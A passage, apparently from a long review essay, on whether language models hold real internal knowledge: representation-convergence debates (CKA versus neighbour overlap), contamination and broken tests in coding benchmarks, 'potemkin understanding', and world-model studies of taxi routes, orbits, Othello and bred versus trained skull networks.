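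Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its parameters aren't public. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, tried some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He published the results in the commentary with Dehaene and colleagues, and he considers the main findings confirmed. But on questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't show that Qwen reasons in two steps. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes.

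### Looking for jokes and drawings

Few published studies seem to have used these methods on humour, but Nanda's team found one result by accident. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and the lens showed them when the model read ambiguous text such as crossword clues, lines of poetry and wordplay. When given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally replied that it was a pun on "beat". When the researchers subtracted the pattern for these tokens, Qwen described the nutritional benefits of eggs instead.

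The effect held on average across 50 replies to each prompt, but the researchers used only two pun prompts, which they chose because the pattern was strong there. Removing the pattern completely, instead of pushing the activity in the opposite direction, had little effect. The tokens also appeared when Qwen read gibberish, so they may indicate confusion in general. The result is weak evidence that Qwen has an internal signal for "this needs interpreting" and that the signal helps it notice puns, but it doesn't show how Qwen represents the two meanings of "beat".

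Anthropic's *Visual Features Across Modalities* (2025) adds a little more evidence on drawing. Nedungadi and colleagues used probes to look for a planned layout, while this study looked for representations of the objects being drawn. It describes features in a Claude model that respond to an eye or a mouth in ordinary prose, in pictures made of typed characters and in SVG code. A circle in SVG activated the "eye" feature only when it was part of a face. Changing such features while the model was drawing changed the picture to match, for example by turning a frown into a smile.

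A model with a feature like this isn't just recalling a line of code for an eye, because the same circle elsewhere doesn't activate the feature. But Claude models can take images as input, so the feature may come as much from photographs as from text. Researchers could look for the same features in a model trained only on text and code. For the unicorn, they could find the internal pattern that marks one oval as the head, move that pattern to another oval, and see where the model puts the horn.

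## Whether different models arrive at the same representations

Two separately trained models need not represent a horse in the same way, and the lists of numbers they use may differ in length. But the theory of causal states suggests that models that predict text well should make many of the same distinctions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes, including networks trained only on pictures, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

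The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things; here the shadows are photographs and sentences. A photograph of a horse and a sentence about a horse both depend on what horses are like, so good models of photographs and of sentences might contain similar information about horses. If so, comparing models would help researchers find out what the models have learned about the world without having to choose a property to look for, as they do with a probe.

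### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- A model that has to do many tasks has fewer ways to do all of them, so general models have less room to differ.
- If there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to find it. Small ones may settle for different approximations.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks. It would stop them from using their extra parameters to reach the same answers in needlessly different ways.

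These are reasons for models to agree, but not necessarily on the truth, since models could also agree on a widespread mistake.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It applies to models that learn which observations tend to occur close together. The best such model gives two observations a and b the similarity

log [ P(a near b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant.

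If horses and stables occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the first term is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In the ideal world, every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so a model of pictures and a model of sentences learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and sentences don't match up neatly. Thousands of photographs fit "a horse in a field", and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument makes convergence plausible, but only experiments can show how much models converge.

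### Neighbours among pictures and captions

Two models' lists of numbers can't be compared directly, because the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth number in the other. Researchers instead compare how each model arranges the same set of items. For most of their evidence, Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they found the k items with the most similar activity in each model, and calculated

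overlap = (number of neighbours that the two models share) / k, averaged over all items.

Suppose k is 3. If item a's nearest neighbours are b, c and d in one model and b, d and e in the other, the models share two of the three, so the overlap is 2/3. With 1,000 items and k = 10, two random sets of neighbours would share 10 × 10/999 ≈ 0.1 neighbours on average, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 1%.

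Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks also had more similar representations. But 60 of the 78 had one of two older designs and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were artificial. Training on unusual images could make a model both worse at classification and unlike the others, so greater ability may not have caused the similarity.

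Huh and colleagues also compared models of text with models of images. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave only the pictures to vision models and only the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the match. The highest overlap was 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

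They also found that language models trained only on text arranged the words for 20 colours much as people perceive the colours. A calculation based on which colours tend to occur close together in photographs produced a similar arrangement. The test is small, but it shows how text can carry information about something visible.

### A score for the whole arrangement

Neighbour overlap ignores everything outside each item's closest neighbours. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. For each model, subtract the average list from every item's list, then calculate how similar each pair of items is by multiplying their lists together. This gives one table of similarities, K, for the first model and another, L, for the second. CKA measures how well the tables match:

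CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²), where the sums run over all pairs of items i and j.

The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The two measures can disagree completely. In this invented example, each model represents six animals by a single number:

| | Horse | Donkey | Whale | Dolphin | Eagle | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
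| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the overlap is perfect. But CKA is only 0.25, because model A puts the horse far from the eagle, while model B puts it midway between the whale and the eagle. Conversely, if two models place all animals far from all vehicles, CKA can be close to 1 even if every animal has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, because the large distances dominate the sums.

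Huh and colleagues tried CKA early on and found only a very weak trend toward alignment, even between models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap because, as they put it, the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical. That choice is reasonable, but a shared model of reality would presumably include more than which things are most alike.

### Taking chance into account

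Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and when the lists are long and the items are few, even unrelated representations get a CKA well above 0. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 scores, and the highest of 768 scores tends to be higher by chance than the highest of 50.

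Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each picture with the caption of a random other picture and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of the results exceeded as the threshold t, and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the observed score is below t.

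They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using Huh and colleagues' set of 1,024 pictures and captions. CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Even when two models had the same items as neighbours, the distances to those neighbours differed.

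Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to which. Huh and colleagues' main evidence is still valid because it was neighbour overlap, but the claim that models share an overall arrangement of everything loses most of its support.

In April 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave* raised a problem for neighbour overlap too. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*, it found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger sets of items unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion. In Shi and colleagues' own measurements, with k fixed at 10, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384.

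The fall is less severe than it looks because chance overlap falls even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap went from roughly twice the chance level to 14 times. The test also becomes harder as the set grows. A horse's ten nearest neighbours may include cows and dogs among 256 photographs but only horses among 16,384, and choosing between horses depends on details that captions leave out. When Shi and colleagues instead kept the number of neighbours, k, at a fixed share of the set, the overlap stayed fairly stable. So the representations of vision and language models seem to match much better on broad groups of things than on fine distinctions within them.

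### Models that have learned nothing

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang compared language models with one another instead of with vision models. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded each model's activity at the last token of each problem. They then did the same with untrained copies, whose parameters were still random.

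| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

By both measures, the untrained models were more similar to each other than the trained models were. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

Besides shared architecture, similar wording in the problems could explain why untrained models agree. Two problems with nearly the same words will produce similar activity in almost any network, trained or not. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because breaking up the pairs removes the effect of shared wording along with everything else. Untrained models are therefore a more demanding comparison than shuffling for tests between language models. Shared wording matters less for Huh and colleagues' comparison of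 pictures with captions, since a picture and its caption have no words in common.

The trained models' average CKA of 0.612 may also combine high similarity in early layers with low similarity in later ones. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The trained models' CKA was 0.875 before that point, about the same as for untrained models, and 0.274 after it. If the average covers both parts, the difference from untrained models may come mostly from the later layers.

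Other results differ on whether training makes models' representations more similar. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger gap for one pair of language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, whose CKA was about 0.81 without training and 0.01 with it. It attributes this to a few very large activations in the trained models, which can dominate CKA and hide other similarities. But *The Platonic Defense* (2026), which studied encoders trained without labels, found 30 to 100 times more agreement between trained models than between untrained ones. Architecture is therefore unlikely to explain all agreement between models, but a claim that two language models learned the same thing still needs evidence that untrained copies agree less.

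### Agreement where models fail

Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems that few of the models solved than on problems that most of them solved. The opposite should hold if models agree because they represent the world correctly. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder problems, as was CKA when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters.

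This pattern was clear for science and misconceptions but almost absent for common sense. It was reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do similar things, whereas a science question allows many routes to the answer. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing. Models can all be wrong even when agreement between them is high.

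They interpret the fall in CKA after the decision point as a sign that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. But some of the fall could come from differences in tokenization. The last layers produce scores for a model's own vocabulary, and different model families split text into different tokens, so those layers might differ even if the reasoning were the same.

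Usama and Chang also looked for shared information that models don't use. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the activity the probe relied on, 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on which problems they included. But the probe may predict success from something as simple as how difficult a question looks. A model doesn't need that information to answer the question, so removing it is a weak test of whether models share the information they do need.

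### Which relations and which distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared neighbour overlap, a local measure that does not depend on exact distances, with CKA, a global measure that does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison changes both scale and dependence on distances. Separating the two required a global measure that does not depend on exact distances.

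You et al. compared models by counting the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. It is built by linking the closest two items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links. The tree for model A's animals links horse with donkey, whale with dolphin and eagle with hawk, and joins the three pairs with two longer links.

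They also made a stricter version of each measure. A shared neighbour or link counted fully only if the two models gave it the same distance, and otherwise had the weight

exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ),

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

After calibration, better models agreed more on neighbours and on the links in their trees. As τ became smaller, making the test stricter, the scores fell and the trend gradually flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, across the whole arrangement, but much less on exact distances. The gradual weakening is informative, but we can learn little from the strictest settings, since almost no two models could pass a test in which a 10% difference counts as complete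 failure.

The claim about the whole arrangement is less secure. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The models also shared more of the remaining, longer links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size.

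### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October, also questioned Gröger and colleagues' calibration. They start from the average CKA after shuffling:

chance CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items and D is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. With 1,024 items and D = 100 in both layers, chance CKA is about 0.10. If D is 400 in one of them, it is about 0.20. Chance neighbour overlap, by contrast, is k / (n − 1) in every layer.

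This matters because the calibration looks for the best layers again after each shuffle. The threshold then comes close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which need not be the pair that matched best before shuffling. Here is what can happen, with invented scores:

| | Best CKA | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Larger model | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

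The larger model matches the vision model better, but its calibrated score is slightly lower because a layer other than the one that scored 0.36 has a high chance level. If the layer that scored 0.36 has a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating against that level would give 0.29.

Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of open language models, where 1 means that it always rose with size and −1 that it always fell:

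| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only for Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, from either the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

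That seems right, though their results don't prove that global convergence is real. They cover only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, so the trends could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues had also expected that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair would preserve the trend for LLaMA-1, but it didn't. Gröger and colleagues' method is still a sound way to test whether two models' representations are more similar than chance would predict, but it is less reliable for deciding whether one pair of models is more similar than another.

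Even neighbour overlap depends on choices made before any calibration. When Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activation values, overlap in BLOOMZ's middle layers rose with model size (a trend of 0.84). Without trimming, overlap fell with size (−0.92), and the CKA trend also reversed.

### What the disagreement leaves

The measures give different results partly because of these technical choices and partly because the models themselves differ. Vision and language models differ in which things they place further apart, as well as in how far apart they place them. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models might put all distances in the same order and differ only in how much they stretch them, which would lower CKA without affecting neighbours. Allowing for such stretching, beyond a simple change of scale, explained only about 0.1% or less of the difference in distances.

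*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that a model represents each thing roughly as a sum of its attributes, and that models share the attributes but weight them differently. A horse and a donkey both have hooves and manes, live on farms and are ridden, so they will be close under almost any weighting. A horse and a whale share little besides being mammals, so the distance between them depends heavily on how much weight a particular model gives that attribute. This would explain why models agree on which things are close neighbours but differ on larger distances.

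Bangachev and colleagues also found that representations in language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers for uses such as search, match more closely for common words than for rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a representation shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. This fits the earlier calculation that learning rare facts does little to improve a model's predictions. A close match on common words such as "horse" is therefore a poor guide to how closely models match on rare ones such as "okapi".

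How much this evidence supports the Platonic claim depends on what counts as the same representation. Yao and colleagues argue that the claim can't be assessed until its supporters specify this. Almost any two models can be made to match if any linear transformation is allowed and each list has at least as many numbers as there are items. If distances must be identical, models of different sizes will hardly ever match. The neighbour measures fall between these extremes, and they detect real but modest agreement.

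*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the shared endpoint in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. The paper objects that these probabilities aren't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to them. One could reply that models converge on representations of those probabilities, but that reply works only if the agreement comes from the world rather than from something else the models have in common.

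Models' representations might also agree for at least two other reasons. Language models share much of their training text and most of their architecture, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the world. Agreement between a language model and a vision model is better evidence because their inputs are so different, and it fits the finding that pretraining on text can help with pictures. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so both models might place horses near donkeys because both animals appear on farms, not because either model has information about their shape. Landau and Keren raise the related objection that measures of similarity can't settle what a representation is about. Researchers could test whether shape matters here with photographs of animals against plain backgrounds and captions that describe only their bodies.

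None of these comparisons can show that a model uses the patterns it shares with other models. Two copies of the same model score 1 on every measure, whether or not their later layers use those patterns. Testing whether they do requires an intervention.

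## Correct output without the knowledge it seems to require

A language model can pass a test without the knowledge the test seems to require. For example, it can draw a cat by reproducing memorised SVG code. Researchers have looked for less obvious cases in programming tests, definitions of concepts, taxi routes, planetary orbits and a picture of a skull.

### Programming tests with leaked answers

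SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether language models can repair real software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and it has to change the code so that it passes all of a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was hidden tests that required details of one particular solution. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the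 problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

Flaws like this make models look worse than they are, but they also give an advantage to a model whose training data included the original fix, because it can supply the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project in question, had added this option around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem set, while the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

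OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each problem to find out whether they had seen the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These transcripts are selected examples, with no count of how many fixes each model could reproduce. They show that contamination happened but not how much it raised any score, since a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

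Contamination undermines the inference that the task requires the knowledge, because a model can remember the fix instead of finding the fault. Faulty tests can also undermine the earlier inference that the model did the task. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public problems are broken, including some whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of the problems, inadequate test coverage was the fault engineers named most often. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

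The best way to tell whether a model is relying on a memorized fix is to test it on unpublished problems. An easier way is to alter a published problem so that the published fix is no longer enough. For example, the fix that Gemini memorized stops usernames from ending in a line break. If the altered problem also required the last character to be a letter, a model that only reproduced the old fix would fail.

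### Definitions that a model can't apply

Even new questions can mislead if they are valid tests only for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it said that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

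They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. As an invented example, suppose students who misunderstand haiku make one of only two mistakes. The teacher shows them two three-line poems and asks whether each is a haiku.

| How the poems are judged | Autumn poem (5, 7 and 5 syllables) | City poem (4, 6 and 4 syllables) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Yes | No |
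| Student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | No | No |
| Student who accepts any three-line poem | Yes | Yes |
| Program that accepts any poem that mentions a season | Yes | No |

Only students who know the rule answer both questions correctly, so two questions are enough to test them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation f assigns "valid" or "invalid" to every possible example, f* is the correct one, and a set of questions S is a keystone if

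f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for every interpretation f that a person might have.

The condition covers only human interpretations. The program in the bottom row passes the exam and would then accept a sonnet about spring.

The researchers measured how often this happens by testing seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

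| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for the yes-or-no task is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing gives a rate of 1. This task has the highest published rate, even though the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

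One objection is that stating a definition is a poor test of understanding, even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly before counting them as having passed. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better afterward. But to succeed at that later stage, a model had to answer ten more questions without a mistake, which a model that is right 90% of the time would do only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

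More seriously, the study didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. The paper includes mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one in iambic pentameter. Some labels also depend on judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. And some of the literary concepts depend on sound, which tokens obscure, so a model that fails to produce a slant rhyme may lack information about pronunciation rather than about what a slant rhyme is.

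Another of their tests partly avoids these problems by comparing a model with itself. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason in writing, did so only about 1.5% of the time. In another test, models graded their own answers to questions they had written, and o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time. The large difference between o3-mini's results on the two tests suggests that the rates depend heavily on the set-up.

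The study is good evidence that we can infer much less from a model's correct definition than from a person's, but the exact rates deserve little weight. To test whether a model can use a concept, researchers have to ask it to apply the concept to new cases, including near misses like the ruined puns.

### Legal turns in Manhattan

A single definition is easy to memorise, but a long series of correct steps seems to require more than memorisation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists containing an origin, a destination and turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained transformers to predict the next turn without giving them a map. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, meaning a street led that way from the intersection.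 The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no information about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

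A better test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi can continue in the same ways after either route, so a model with a map should accept the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

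They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the models and found that this conclusion was wrong for the model trained on random walks. Its internal activity almost always identified the current intersection. When they changed that activity to identify a different intersection, one next to the destination, the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

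| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that can be read from the activity at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the encoded position usually works | 14.9% | 94.0% |

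The first four rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. Without detours, the two models look the same. But the model trained on shortest routes has a poor internal map, and it fails almost completely when one turn in ten is a detour. It does have an internal compass that tracks the direction of the destination, which may help explain how it completes familiar trips.

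The random-walk model made mistakes because it stopped representing the taxi's position accurately. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns interfere with one another. The mistakes happened mostly when the taxi had made many turns and was still far from its goal, which was rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already objected that the test trips required longer planning than the training trips. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues got similar maps from trips chosen in the same way as the training trips.

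The model trained on shortest routes can find a route without having a usable map. Detours show this because they take the model off the routes it learned in training. The impossible map was less reliable evidence, since a model with a good map could also produce one by losing track of its position.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those orbits by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described only by the positions of its sun and planets over time. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999).

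They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Newton's law makes the rest easy to calculate from the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

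The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. A program of this kind will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the model's predictions may not have followed any law. Also, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly have learned the masses from the positions. Two other results avoid the problem with masses. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

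Accurate predictions of planetary motion don't show that a model has learned Newton's law, because Kepler's earlier method makes the same predictions without it. To distinguish these possibilities, Vafa and colleagues gave the model a few examples of a new task that would be easy for anyone who knew the law. This transfer experiment can't show that the information is absent from the model. They didn't look inside the model, and the taxi study shows that doing so can change the conclusion.

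The researchers used the same approach with Othello. They trained networks on games, then taught them a series of small yes-or-no tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the discs. A network that built on an internal board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 on this, and an untrained copy scored 0.71. Some networks trained to output the board itself put discs in the wrong places but still produced boards with the right legal moves. A board like the one in Othello-GPT can therefore be good enough to predict moves but of little help with other tasks.

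### One skull, two networks

Asking more questions would eventually have distinguished the models discussed so far from models that have the knowledge. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each take the position of a pixel and return its colour. When run on every pixel, both draw the same picture of a skull. That picture is each network's entire behaviour, so nobody could tell the two apart by their outputs.

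One network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing their favourites from slightly altered versions. The researchers gave the other network the same structure but random starting weights, and trained it to copy the skull by gradually reducing its errors, as developers do with language models.

They then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. Activity inside the bred network was symmetrical from an early layer, while the trained network seemed to build the two sides separately and make them match only in the final picture.

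Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. The same output doesn't imply the same knowledge. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general point formally, that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed but differ under an intervention. The difference should matter when the networks learn something new. A direct test would be to train both networks on only the left half of a skull with a wider mouth and see which one also widens the right half of the mouth.

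A network that draws a skull is very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues call their own analogy imperfect. The comparison also favours the bred network. Breeding makes small random changes and keeps the pictures people like, so it favours networks that respond well to such changes. The other network was trained only to copy one picture accurately, and its training covered every pixel, so there were no new inputs to handle. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and it can save parameters by using the same information in many places.

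The direct evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, and did so in all three trials. GPT-3 may have added animals and stationery by separate methods, but two sums are weak evidence. Othello-GPT's separate rules for particular squares are a better example. But swapping "France" for "China" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 often affected its answers to several different questions, so it shares at least some information across questions.

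The skulls show that perfect output doesn't guarantee well-organised knowledge, but not how common fractured representations are in language models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models may still have them even when their answers no longer reveal them. If so, researchers couldn't test the hypothesis with questions alone. They could instead find the activity that a model uses to add pencils, alter it, and check whether the model's sums about chickens change too.

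### People take shortcuts too

A common reply to studies like these is that people do the same. Students memorise answers, and most city residents would draw a bad map of their city. If we still say that those residents know the city, it seems unfair to demand a perfect map from a model.

The reply is right that knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. The random-walk model had an accurate map and sometimes lost its place, as a person with a good map might. The reply also gives a good reason to test people on the same items, which the potemkin study should have done. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, by Lappin (2026), describes how much the conditions of such a comparison can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", the verb has to agree with "man". Several older transformers were nearly perfect on sentences like this when they lacked a phrase such as "near the cabinet",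 but did worse than chance when they included one, while people generally did better. A later researcher pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models hadn't. When he put two example sentences in the prompt, a small version of another model did at least as well as people.

But the reply doesn't justify inferring knowledge from a correct answer, because a model may take shortcuts that examiners don't guard against. For example, a model might memorise the fixes to hundreds of software faults, which few students could do.

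People who rely on shortcuts can also usually recover when those shortcuts fail. A driver who doesn't know Manhattan well will usually try the next street if one is closed, whereas the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 8% of the time when one turn in ten was a detour. Vafa and colleagues didn't test drivers, so the size of the difference is unknown. Giving taxi drivers the same trips and forced detours, without a map, would show how much of the model's failure people share.

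## Wrong output despite the knowledge

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still give a wrong answer. GPT-5.1, for example, rejected far more false puns once it had to write out both words and their meanings. Researchers will underestimate models if they treat every failure as ignorance, but they can't learn anything from a test unless they count some failures that way.

### Competence and performance

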